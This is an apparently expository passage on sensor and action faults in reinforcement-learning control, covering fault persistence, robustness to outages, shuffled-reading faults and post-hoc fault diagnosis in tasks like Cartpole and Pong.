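Two sensors can fail equally often and still pose very different problems. Suppose a working sensor fails with probability a at each step, and a failed one recovers with probability b. In the long run,

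$$\text{share of steps with a fault} = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{average length of a fault} = \frac{1}{b}$$

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the faults are independent from step to step. They affect 10% of steps and last 1.1 steps on average. With a = 0.0022 and b = 0.02, they still affect 10% of steps but last 50 steps on average. On Hopper, 50 steps is 0.4 seconds without a reading, which is long enough that a balancing robot can fall.

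A policy with a memory can cope with short gaps in its sensor data. In *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025), one of several cooperating agents lost its audio on a random half of all steps, so a typical gap lasted two steps. The success rate fell only from 91.4% to 85.2%. DreamerV3 also has a memory, but it lost 17.6 points when a dark zone covered 9% of the maze. The dark zone may do more harm because a robot inside it stays blind until it finds its way out, though the tasks and sensors differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

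According to *MEMBOT* (2025), most earlier work tested synthetic noise without modelling outages that persist over time. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) does model such outages. At the start of each training episode, its software switched off each of 114 sensors with probability 0.3 and kept the disabled ones off until the episode ended. The resulting policy performed almost as well as one trained for a single fixed set of working sensors.

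*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) includes a less noticeable fault, which shuffles some sensors' readings across time so that each value is plausible by itself but no longer fits the others. A program that only checks whether readings fall within their normal range would not detect it.

In *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026) ask how an operator could work out afterwards what went wrong. They recorded runs of up to 200 steps in seven standard tasks, including Cartpole and the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Their faults affect actions instead of sensors. Each fault is a fixed rule that replaces the policy's chosen action, such as moving the cart left when the policy chooses right. The rule applies at each step with a set probability, and a probability of 1 makes the fault persistent.

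A persistent fault of this kind is easier to identify than an intermittent one, because the same rule has to explain every step. An intermittent fault may or may not occur at each step, so a run of 200 steps has 2²⁰⁰ possible histories. If the task has no randomness, the operator can rule out most of them by using a simulator to predict the next state exactly. In a task where the agent sometimes slips by chance, an unexpected state may not indicate a fault.

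Both kinds differ from zero-mean noise because the rule makes the same substitution whenever it applies, so the errors need not cancel. The intermittent faults in the recorded runs are simpler than many real ones. Natan and colleagues mention parts that fail when they overheat, and such a part would probably stay faulty until it cooled. In their software, whether the fault occurs at one step does not depend on earlier steps, so long outages are rare unless the fault probability is close to 1.
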